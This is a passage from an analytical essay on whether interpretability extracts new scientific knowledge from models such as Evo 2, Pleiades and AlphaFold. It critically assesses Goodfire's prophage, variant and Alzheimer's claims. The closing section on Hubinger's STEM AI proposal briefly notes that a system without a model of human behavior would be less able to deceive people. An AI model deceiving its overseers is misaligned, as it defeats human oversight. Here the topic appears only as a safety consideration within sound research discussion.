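| Helices and sheets in the protein that a gene encodes | Laid the activations over structures predicted by AlphaFold 3 |
| Mutations that shift a gene's reading frame or end it early | Introduced mutations into thousands of human genes |
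| Motifs near the start of human genes | Compared them with known binding sites of transcription factors |

Biologists already knew about every one of these. The search was unlikely to find anything else because it starts from a known concept. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public tool for browsing the features, has the same limit because it displays those that correspond to known genomic concepts.

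None of these checks intervened on the features themselves. Goodfire reported some promising experiments in using features to steer the DNA that Evo 2 generates, but said the work was at an early stage.

### An outside test of the prophage feature

The prophage feature is the best candidate for a useful discovery tool, because bacterial genomes probably contain many viral sequences that nobody has labeled. Brixi and colleagues found that it also activates on CRISPR spacers, pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. The feature still activated when they scrambled a spacer's letters. They take this as evidence that Evo 2 has learned to associate spacers with viruses instead of memorizing particular viral sequences. That's reasonable, but a scrambled spacer isn't viral DNA, so the feature must partly respond to the surrounding DNA.

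The feature also activated on some stretches of DNA that geNomad, a standard detection program, had not labeled as viral. Some of these stretches contained genes typical of prophages. Brixi and colleagues suggested that features like this one could help find unexplored biological systems.

A group at the US National Library of Medicine, the University of Utah and elsewhere has tested the feature independently. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, used 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature worked cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance:

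- the Evo 2 feature scored 0.636
- a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680
- ProkBERT-mini, a model with only 110 million parameters, scored 0.658
- geNomad, the best program tested, scored about 0.79.

One feature came impressively close to a trained classifier, which is good evidence that Evo 2 represents something real about viruses in bacteria. But a biologist who wants to find prophages would do better with geNomad, which mostly looks for similarities to known viral genes.

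The benchmark also produced some candidates for new knowledge. Together, the language models in the test flagged 305 regions that the reference data didn't label as prophages. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak viral signal, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, or were probably not viral. Unexplained activations of the Evo 2 feature might contain a similar mix, with a few real prophages among many regions that only resemble them. The benchmark candidates came from the models' predictions, so nobody had to interpret a feature to find them.

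### The tree of life

Six months after Evo 2's release, Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) reported that the model represents evolutionary relationships as a shape in its activations. The researchers used more than 2,400 species of bacteria whose family tree biologists had worked out from 120 shared genes. For each species, they sampled random stretches covering about 5% of its genome and averaged the activations, which gave one point per species in a space of thousands of dimensions. They sampled at random because related species have similar genes, and similar inputs would produce similar activations whatever the model had learned.

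The points lie on a curved surface. To measure distance along it, the researchers linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbors and found the shortest route through the links. The length of these routes grew in proportion to evolutionary distance for all but the most distant species. The researchers also trained a transformation that reduces the space to ten dimensions, in which similarity tracks the known evolutionary tree directly. Distances in the reduced space had a correlation of 0.98 with evolutionary distances, and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that the researchers had left out of training.

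The tree was both the training target and the standard for checking the result, so this is again known biology. It's also unclear how much Evo 2 has learned about descent. Related bacteria have similar patterns in their DNA, such as how often G and C appear or which of several equivalent three-letter codes is most common, and random sampling doesn't remove these patterns. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters were enough to predict positions in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9. Biologists have known for decades that such frequencies are similar in related species. Evo 2 may therefore recognize the patterns typical of a species and use them to predict the next letter.

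This would be useful for a predictor to learn, and it wouldn't require working out which species descended from which. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein language models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, even though they do well on their usual tasks. The interesting species would be those that Evo 2 places differently from the accepted tree. If spelling habits couldn't explain the difference and new genetic evidence then favored Evo 2's placement, people would have learned something about evolution from the model.

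In *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, a page for potential customers, Goodfire describes its work on Alzheimer's disease, rather than these results, as the first major scientific finding from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That work used a different DNA model, Pleiades.

### EVEE and 4.2 million variants

When Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic announced their collaboration in 2025, Goodfire said that genomics models might contain patterns "beyond current human understanding". In 2026 the partners released EVEE, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer. It covers the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database of differences in human DNA and their effects on health. About 2 million of these are labeled "uncertain significance", which gives patients and doctors little to act on.

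Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes EVEE, which has two parts. The first is a probe that predicts whether a variant causes disease. It takes the differences between Evo 2's activations for the normal sequence and for the variant, and records which ones occur together rather than averaging them over the sequence, since a motif may matter only in a certain context. On 839,000 single-letter variants, the probe scored 0.997 out of 1 for ranking harmful variants above harmless ones. On short insertions and deletions, which it wasn't trained on, it scored 0.991.

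The second part tries to explain each variant. Goodfire trained further probes to detect known elements, such as the splice sites where cells cut a gene's message, and measures how much a variant changes each probe's output:

disruption = probe's output for the variant − probe's output for the normal sequence.

Suppose the splice-site probe gives 0.95 for the normal sequence and 0.15 for the variant. The disruption is −0.80, so the variant probably damages a splice site. A language model then combines the largest disruptions with information about the gene and writes a short explanation.

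Goodfire tested these explanations on 154 well-studied variants, using another language model to score them. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from basic information about the variant alone. This suggests that Evo 2's activations added information the language model didn't already have. But a language model may give an explanation a high score because it sounds right, and the evaluation didn't test the proposed mechanisms in cells.

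The disease score is a prediction rather than extracted knowledge, since a doctor learns from it that a variant is probably harmful but not why. The explanations go beyond prediction, because a geneticist can test in the laboratory, without Evo 2, whether a variant damages a splice site. But each explanation covers only one variant. The next patient's variant needs another run of the model, and EVEE doesn't produce a general rule comparable to Nanog's 10.5-letter spacing.

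The explanations also can't describe a new kind of mechanism, because probes can only be trained on concepts that have already been labeled. Goodfire acknowledges this and suggests adding sparse autoencoders. For now, EVEE applies known concepts to variants that nobody has had time to study. This could be very valuable to patients, but it is less ambitious than finding patterns beyond human understanding.

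The accuracy figures need outside confirmation because they come from a company that sells interpretability and a partner that disclosed a financial interest in the technology. The study was also still in peer review when Goodfire published its account. ClinVar is a fairly easy test, too. Brixi and colleagues note that it is biased toward well-studied variants, and experts often classify variants by easily learned rules, for instance that ending a gene early is usually harmful. A high score on labeled variants may therefore overstate how well the probe does on the 2 million uncertain ones. However, the preprint, *EVEE*, reports that performance carries over to laboratory measurements of the effects of many mutations in four disease genes.

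Independent results for Evo 2 itself are mixed. *Beyond the Black Box* tested the smaller version on ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood vessel disorder, using the change in log probability. Evo 2 scored 0.797 on 309 variants. On the 39 variants that all the methods could score, it reached 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's specialized predictor. That sample is tiny, and Goodfire's trained probe should do better than the raw model. Still, the gap is consistent with Brixi and colleagues' own tests, where Evo 2 led on variants outside genes but trailed AlphaMissense on single-letter changes within them.

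popEVE, another variant predictor, shows how much people can learn from a model's outputs alone. According to the Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis*, researchers ran it on about 30,000 undiagnosed patients with severe developmental disorders. It pointed to 123 genes not previously linked to such disorders, and other laboratories have since confirmed 25 of them.

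## An Alzheimer's blood test: from model features to a simple classifier

EVEE has to run Evo 2 for every new variant, but Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease produced a classifier that runs without the large model it was derived from. Goodfire published the work in January 2026 with Prima Mente, an AI company that studies brain diseases.

### A model of DNA in the blood

When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the blood as short fragments, which biologists call cell-free DNA. One clue to which cells the fragments came from is methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags on the DNA. The pattern differs between cell types, such as neurons and white blood cells, even though they have the same genome.

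The length of a DNA fragment is another clue. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026), about 147 letters are thought to wrap around each spool, and a linking protein holds about 20 more. The most common fragment length is therefore about 167 letters.

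Prima Mente trained its 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl tag. Pleiades learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. Neither task involved predicting disease. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a second network on Pleiades's activations, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

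The samples contained over 30 billion fragments. The researchers kept only those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. The second network summarizes the fragments from each region, combines those summaries into one for each person, and makes its prediction from that.

### Fragment length instead of methylation

The researchers expected the network to rely mainly on methylation, which a 2024 review, *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer's Disease*, had singled out as especially promising. Probes on Pleiades's last layer recovered methylation and fragment length accurately, but recovered a fragment's position in the genome less accurately. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and used attribution to find the features behind the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the network's performance, and all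 nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

When the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve, with length changing smoothly from one end to the other. They measured how sharply the curve bends, as a sign of which lengths Pleiades represents most precisely, and found that 147 and 167 letters stood out. (The account describes the bend at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.) Biologists already knew that both lengths mattered, so this was mostly a check on the method, but it also helped the researchers choose which size ranges to measure next.

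Length may have dominated partly because Pleiades makes it easy to extract. A network trained on only 81 people will tend to use the most accessible information, and a different model might have made other information from the same blood more accessible.

### Eleven measurements

To find out whether length was enough, the researchers computed seven statistics, such as the median length and the share of fragments in certain size ranges, for each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. If a laboratory procedure shortened all of someone's fragments equally, the ranks would stay the same. The classifier can therefore detect only whether a patient's fragments are unusually short in some regions compared with others, not whether they are shorter overall.

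The researchers repeated the feature selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the features chosen at least 90 times. This left eleven features, which they combined in a logistic regression. The share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome core appeared especially often among the eleven.

With 2,478 candidates, about 124 would pass a standard 5% significance test by chance. Resampling offers limited protection, because a feature that happens to separate these 81 people will also separate most resamples of them. The important test was on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. They differed from the first group mainly in age and method of diagnosis, though laboratories may also have collected and sequenced their blood differently.

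Goodfire measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the ranking score from DeepMind's test on harmful requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it is

AUROC = pairs in the right order ÷ all pairs of one patient and one healthy person

A pair is in the right order if the patient gets the higher score. Suppose 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 didn't. There would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs, and a score of 0.78 would mean that the classifier put about 122 of them in the right order. These were the results on the OPTIMA cohort:

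| Features used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Share of fragments from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

### How much 25 people can establish

The interval for fragment length lies entirely above 0.5, so the classifier probably detected a real difference between the two groups in this cohort. Goodfire also claims that length generalizes better than the other kinds of features, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, so both could have a true score of 0.7.

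Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference either, so it's better to estimate the difference directly. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16

The observed difference is 0.78 − 0.55 = 0.23, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. The interval is approximate because both classifiers were scored on the same people, so their errors may be correlated. A correlation of about 0.5 would be enough to make the difference statistically significant. The researchers could settle this by resampling the 25 people and recalculating the difference each time, but Goodfire gives an interval only for each classifier separately.

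The gain from combining all three kinds of feature is even less certain. An increase from 0.78 to 0.84 amounts to a change in nine or ten of the 156 pairs in the example. A single patient belongs to 13 pairs, so one patient moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top could produce the whole improvement.

Goodfire also tried the final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where it scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. That may be right, but a classifier that failed on new datasets in general would also score about 0.5. Testing it on a cohort of both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients, with all the blood handled the same way, would distinguish between these explanations.

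### Confounders

Goodfire acknowledges that its cohorts were small and came from a limited population, and that fragment length might reflect how people collected the samples instead of the disease. This last possibility is serious. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can both change fragment lengths. It also cites a study in which the proportion of short fragments rose half an hour after healthy people ate, and the opposite pattern appeared after two hours.

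Ranking the regions removes only changes that affect them all equally. In some tubes, white blood cells release extra DNA during storage, which would probably alter regions associated with immune cells more than those associated with neurons. The classifier could therefore still detect storage time, as in the earlier hospital example. Testing on a second cohort helps only if that cohort doesn't have the same problem.

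Another Alzheimer's study shows how easily such a factor can go unnoticed. In *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025) measured methylation in 35 patients and 35 controls and found that an unknown variable explained much of the variation. They linked it to DNA outside the normal size range, which was present in about half the samples. Common ways of measuring the amount of DNA don't distinguish this DNA from the rest. After they adjusted for the variable and corrected for the number of sites tested, no single methylation site differed significantly between patients and controls. This fits Goodfire's weak results for methylation.

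Even if the length signal comes from the disease, nobody knows how the disease produces it. Some of the 11 features come from regions near genes with a plausible connection to Alzheimer's, but the genome has so many genes that this is weak evidence of a mechanism.

### Earlier work on fragment length

Cancer researchers had used fragment length for years. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2012 patent based on the observation that cancer patients have shorter fragments. They describe later tests that classify patients from length statistics, sometimes with logistic regression. Researchers had also studied fragment length in diseases of the brain and nervous system. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 stroke patients with 20 healthy people. A poster by Heuer (2024) reported shorter fragments in two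 cohorts of patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

Goodfire says that nobody had systematically applied this approach to Alzheimer's, though a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and colleagues had already reported a difference in fragment lengths. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the abstract, patients and healthy older people had similar total amounts of cell-free DNA, but patients had less at the usual peaks of about 166 and 500 letters. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, also mentions fragmentation as a possible diagnostic sign.

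The evidence for an overall difference in length is mixed. Macías and colleagues found no significant difference between the median lengths in patients (167 letters) and controls (165 letters). But Goodfire's classifier compares regions within each person, so it could be right even if the overall lengths are the same. On the first of the four tests, the general idea was not new, but the particular combination of regions would be new knowledge if it is confirmed.

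### Would ordinary statistics have found it?

Finding the signal wouldn't have required Pleiades once someone had thought of including fragment length. The researchers ran the same selection procedure on length, methylation and cell-type features, and it needed only measurements of the fragments and each person's diagnosis, so a statistician could have compared all the candidates without the model. The size thresholds came partly from Pleiades, but 147 and 167 base pairs were already in the literature.

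The link to Alzheimer's also came from a small amount of data. Pleiades learned about DNA from trillions of tokens, but the classifier on top of it learned what distinguishes patients by using data from 81 people, the same data a statistician would have used. Pleiades may have helped by representing the fragments well. To measure how much it helped, researchers would have to compare its ranking of the candidates with one from ordinary statistics on the same data.

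Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", which means deciding what to test first. Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. Suppose 10 of 2,000 candidates are real and the laboratory can test 20. Testing 20 at random would find a real one about one time in ten, while a ranking that made real candidates ten times as common among the top 20 would find one on average.

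This is a sensible use of interpretability, and it doesn't require the model to contain new ideas. The researchers knew about fragment length but had expected methylation to matter more, and studying the network changed their priorities. Extraction is also fairly cheap, because the analysis only has to produce a good list of candidates. Researchers still have to confirm them in the laboratory and in new patients, which will probably cost far more.

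These limits make it hard to accept Goodfire's claim, repeated on its *Life Sciences* page, to a first major finding from a foundation model. BPNet was a small model built for one task, so its results don't count as an earlier finding from a foundation model. But Avsec and colleagues tested some of what they learned from BPNet by editing DNA in living cells, while the evidence for the Alzheimer's signal comes from one test with 25 people. In its research post, Goodfire more carefully calls the work an early proof of concept.

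### Using the classifier in place of Pleiades

The 11-feature classifier does well on one part of the fourth test. A hospital that had sequenced a patient's DNA fragments could calculate the result without a neural network, and doctors could see which regions affected it. But the text of Goodfire's post doesn't include a score for the full Pleiades classifier on the same 25 people, so it's unclear how much less accurate the simpler version is.

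Prima Mente is still running the large model, Pleiades. The trade publication GEN reports that a clinical study called SANDBOX is using it at 15 sites in the UK. GEN also reports that Pleiades has an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein measurements, but doesn't define success. In March 2026 Prima Mente was one of two winners of a competition for AI agents that help with Alzheimer's research, according to AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026).

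Doctors also have blood tests that measure proteins associated with the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared two more in August 2026, bringing the total to four (O'Sullivan, 2026, *FDA clears 2 new Alzheimer's blood tests*). One of the new tests covers people as young as 40 who have symptoms. Goodfire's classifier uses none of the same proteins, so a fragment test would have to outperform these tests or add information to them.

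Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and in its account of the collaboration it promises a further publication. No results seem to have appeared by early October 2026. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, the ICML 2026 paper on Pleiades, mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but no Alzheimer's validation.

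If the true scores are 0.78 for length and 0.55 for methylation, and the errors are independent, a study of about 100 people would usually be enough to show that length does better. Estimating the length classifier's score to within about 0.05 would take around 400 people.

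## Science models used for their predictions, with understanding left behind

Prima Mente kept running Pleiades after Goodfire had derived a simpler classifier from it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is a similar case on a far larger scale. Millions of researchers use its predictions, but only a few groups have studied how it makes them.

### AlphaFold's release and spread

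A protein's shape helps biologists work out what it does and where a drug could attach. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that researchers have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, covering less than 0.1% of proteins with known sequences.

In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy at CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that have been measured but not yet released. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described the model the following July in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, and DeepMind opened a free database of predictions the same month. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins. The total had reached 240 million by February 2026, according to TechBriefly's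 *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026). Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report over 3 million users in more than 190 countries in *AlphaFold*, and Manyika (2026) gives 3.3 million in *Introductory Notes*.

Not all of these predictions are reliable. Fortune (2022) reported that only 17% of human proteins had known structures before AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicted a structure for every human protein, but only about 36% of the predictions were high-confidence. The model gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, so users can see which parts to distrust.

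AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. By November 2025, researchers had used DeepMind's free server to make more than 8 million predictions. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, is building a drug design system based on this work. Another DeepMind model, AlphaProteo, designs new proteins that attach to a chosen target.

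### Effects on experiments and drug research

These models appeal to individual laboratories. John McGeehan, a former director of a British center for enzyme research, told Google DeepMind that AlphaFold had done in a weekend what took his group months and years. In Semafor's *Google's biology tool 'revolutionized science'* (2025), a biologist who studies how sperm binds to eggs said, "We use it for every project."

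AlphaFold's effect on science as a whole is harder to judge. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) studied it for the Innovation Growth Lab in *AI in Science*. According to DeepMind's summary, researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the analysis. The lab describes the findings as not conclusive.

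Hill and Stein found that the overall rate at which laboratories solve structures has hardly changed since 2021. Both results could be right, because the people who adopted AlphaFold may already have been more productive. Hill and Stein cite a separate study in which highly productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt it.

Experimentalists mostly use AlphaFold to help with measurements. In X-ray crystallography, researchers convert a pattern of scattered X-rays into a structure, which is much easier if they start from a good guess. For proteins with no similar known structure, the chance that researchers started from such a guess rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. By the end of the study period, over half of these structures began from an AlphaFold prediction.

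Hill and Stein also found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such increase in early drug research in the three years after the release, though their data were noisy and left out experiments that drug companies never publish.

### A learned energy function

Proteins generally settle into a shape with low free energy, a quantity that depends on the shape and the amino acid sequence. In principle, someone could predict a structure by finding

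the shape s that minimizes E(s, sequence).

Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape requires an accurate formula for the energy E and a way to search an astronomical number of shapes. AlphaFold relies heavily on coevolution in an alignment of related proteins, so it could have learned to predict structure from alignments without learning anything about energy.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suspected that it had learned an approximation to E, and that it needs the alignment only to find roughly the right shape. To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold a sequence together with a candidate structure, called a decoy. They blanked out the decoy's own amino acids so that these couldn't give away the answer. If AlphaFold can judge whether a sequence suits a shape, it should be more confident about good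 decoys than bad ones. Their score for each decoy was

score = pLDDT × pTM × similarity of AlphaFold's output to the decoy.

The first two terms are AlphaFold's confidence measures. The similarity term is needed because AlphaFold, when given a bad decoy, can predict a different shape with high confidence. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and a similarity of 0.3, for example, the score is only about 0.22.

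They tested 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The average correlation between AlphaFold's score and the decoys' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function in the program Rosetta. AlphaFold can't simply have memorized the answers, because its predictions from the sequence alone were poor. It also beat every method that had entered CASP's 2020 contest for judging structures.

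Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that is best near the real structure and roughly tracks how likely each shape is. They didn't write the function down, so anyone who wants to use it has to run AlphaFold. They also studied only AlphaFold's inputs and outputs, not its activations. The main practical benefit was better prediction. They linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose shapes and the other to judge them, and this substantially improved predictions made without alignments for 50 of 123 proteins.

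Later work suggests that the function AlphaFold learned is accurate only near proteins' stable shapes. In *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, researchers found that AlphaFold's scores correlate with how strongly proteins bind to a protein called LC8. They agreed that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but thought it unlikely to resemble the natural one away from those shapes. That fits the isoform experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which AlphaFold 2 left water-repelling patches exposed on incomplete proteins.

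### How proteins fold

Recognizing a protein's final shape is different from knowing how the protein reaches it. Some proteins fold in a single step, and others pause in a partly folded intermediate. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether prediction programs reproduce these ways of folding. They recorded the shapes that seven programs pass through on the way to a prediction, and obtained similar sequences of shapes from DeepMind for AlphaFold 2. They compared these sequences with laboratory data on 170 proteins.

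The seven programs had AUROC scores between 0.56 and 0.68 at separating the two kinds of folding. A simple classifier that used only the length of the protein scored 0.74. AlphaFold's average accuracy across the two kinds was 61%, compared with 66% for the length classifier. It did worse on the intermediates themselves. For seven of nine proteins with experimental data, the overlap between AlphaFold's intermediate and the real one was only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Around a third of its intermediate structures had atoms that clashed, which is physically unrealistic.

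This is compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's result, since a model can recognize a low-energy structure without representing how the protein folds into it. The test could also miss knowledge about folding that a network contains, because nobody trained these programs to make their successive guesses in the order in which a real protein folds. Outeiral and colleagues found a weak signal and suggested trying to extract it.

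After AlphaFold, a biologist could usually find out what shape a protein takes, but couldn't learn from its predictions how the chain folds into that shape, how quickly, or through which intermediates. In the essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who founded DeepMind's science program, also lists as open research questions how proteins change shape and what they do.

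### Inside the folding models

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) say that people had studied protein-folding models extensively as predictors but knew comparatively little about what the models had learned. They examined the activations of ESMFold, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1, which resembles AlphaFold 3. All three models store one list of numbers for each amino acid and another for each pair of amino acids, and update these lists through a long series of blocks.

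The researchers used activation patching, as in the chess experiments. In a protein with two helices joined by a turn, they replaced that region's activations with those from a hairpin, which is two strands running side by side in opposite directions, and they also did the reverse. When they replaced both lists in all 48 blocks, the region took on the other shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

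They then took the successful cases and changed one block at a time. Replacing the numbers for individual amino acids worked only in the early blocks, while replacing those for pairs worked from about block 25 onward. The models seem to first combine the chemistry of individual amino acids into information about pairs, and later turn this into distances.

Electric charge is part of that chemistry. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates positively charged amino acids from negatively charged ones. When they shifted the activations for two neighboring helices toward opposite charges in the early blocks, the models often predicted a hairpin. When they gave the two strands of an existing hairpin the same charge, the predicted strands moved about 10 ångströms farther apart. In the later blocks, linear probes could read the distances between amino acids with an R²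 of about 0.9, and changing those distances also produced hairpins.

A second study, *Structure, Not Sequence*, also locates this geometry in the ESMFold blocks that build the structure. Adding features from these blocks to activations from the language model ESM-2 raised the AUROC for predicting which amino acids touch by 0.318. The added features did little to help predict properties of single amino acids, since the ESM-2 activations already supplied most of that information.

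These experiments are good evidence that folding models use charge and distance, but biochemists already knew that opposite charges stabilize hairpins. Laboratories can't easily test the altered structures, because the models gave them low confidence scores and the researchers found no amino acid sequences that would fold into them.

It is also unclear how general this learned chemistry is. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) summarizes tests of models that predict a protein together with a molecule bound to it. The tests altered the inputs in ways that should have changed the physics. The conclusion was that current models mostly interpolate between examples like those in their training data, rather than learning interactions that carry over to new cases.

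### AlphaGenome and weather forecasting

AlphaGenome, which DeepMind released in June 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements, such as how active a gene is in a particular type of cell. Researchers mainly use it to see how altering a letter changes these predictions. DeepMind reported that the model matched or beat the best other models on 24 of 26 tests of this kind. Kohli writes that such models can identify regulatory relationships that researchers couldn't see before. But as with EVEE, a geneticist with a new variant has to run the model again.

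Weather services routinely use machine-learned models. GraphCast produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute, and its developers reported in 2023 that it was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing forecasts from its own learned model, AIFS, alongside those from its physics-based model.

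Extraction has less to offer in this field because physicists already know the main equations of the atmosphere. The learned models are valuable mostly because they avoid the computation needed to solve those equations, so a forecaster can benefit greatly from one even if it contains no new principle. Kohli describes the same situation in chemistry. DeepMind's GNoME learned to approximate the known laws of quantum chemistry with little computation, and identified 380,000 new materials that it predicted to be stable.

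### Adoption compared with extraction

For protein folding, the two kinds of work compare as follows:

| | Using AlphaFold's predictions | Learning how folding models work |
|---|---|---|
| First major result | 2020 | 2022 |
| Users | Over 3 million | No known count |
| Publications | Over 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold | A few studies |
| Findings | Helped reveal the shape of apoB100, the main protein in "bad cholesterol" | No known new principle of folding that an experiment has confirmed |

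The gap is real, but smaller than these numbers suggest. Someone who looked up a single protein counts as a user of the database, while nobody counts the people who apply a published rule. If researchers extracted a simple law of folding, students could learn it from a textbook without being counted.

Publication counts have a similar problem. Hassabis and colleagues say that over 200,000 papers incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, many more than cite it. That figure presumably includes indirect use, and indirect use of an idea would be much harder to trace. Confirmed findings would be a fairer measure, but a predicted shape for one protein isn't equivalent to a general rule such as Nanog's 10.5-letter spacing. Far more people and money have also gone into prediction, so a fair comparison would have to count confirmed findings for the same amount of effort. There seems to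 be no such count.

### Why predictions spread faster

One reason science models are used mainly for their predictions is that people can check a predicted structure against a measured one. CASP had run this comparison every two years since long before AlphaFold, which gave developers a clear target and biologists a reason to trust the winner. Crystallographers who start from a prediction can also check whether it fits their X-ray data. There is no comparable contest for extracting knowledge from models. A researcher who claims that a feature represents a new mechanism may need months of experiments to confirm it.

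Predictions are also immediately useful to people who know nothing about neural networks. Hassabis and colleagues mention two Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials and then published 15 papers. Extracting knowledge from AlphaFold requires someone who understands both its activations and protein chemistry well enough to recognize something new, and few people do. Isomorphic Labs can sell drugs designed using predictions, but a company would struggle to charge for a general insight that anyone could use once it was public.

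If Zhang and colleagues are right that ESM-2 mainly stores a library of motifs, it may also contain little extractable knowledge that is both compact and new. More interpretability research would help with the shortage of specialists, but it couldn't turn such a library into a short theory.

### Understanding gained from predictions

Kohli argues that scientists can use a model for its predictions without leaving understanding behind. He calls AI "a new lens on our perception of reality itself" and argues that AlphaFold 2 revealed structures that had always existed but were hidden. On this account, biologists gain understanding by studying what the model reveals. European scientists, for instance, used AlphaFold to study an immune protein in honeybees and are applying what they learned to conservation and breeding.

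Hill and Stein's results support him, since basic research grew fastest on the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed for the first time. This is probably the strongest evidence against the need for microscope AI in biology, because researchers gained knowledge that they could use themselves without anyone having to interpret a network. What they gained was mostly knowledge of particular proteins, however. It did not explain why chains fold as they do, and that is the kind of general principle that microscope AI is supposed to provide. (How much this matters depends partly on what counts as understanding, on which philosophers disagree.)

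### AlphaFold and STEM AI

AlphaFold is closer to STEM AI than to microscope AI. STEM AI is a proposal in Hubinger's 2020 survey to train a system only on technical problems. People would use the system's answers directly, and would use interpretability to check that the model's reasoning is confined to those problems. A system with no detailed model of human behavior would be much less able to deceive people.

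Hubinger cited protein folding as a problem where machine learning was already making progress and whose solution could bring huge economic benefits. He thought such benefits might be enough for people who want advanced AI mainly for new technology and cures. AlphaFold 2 succeeded at CASP about six months later. Biologists adopted AlphaFold quickly, which fits his view, although Hill and Stein's drug data suggest that cures will take longer.

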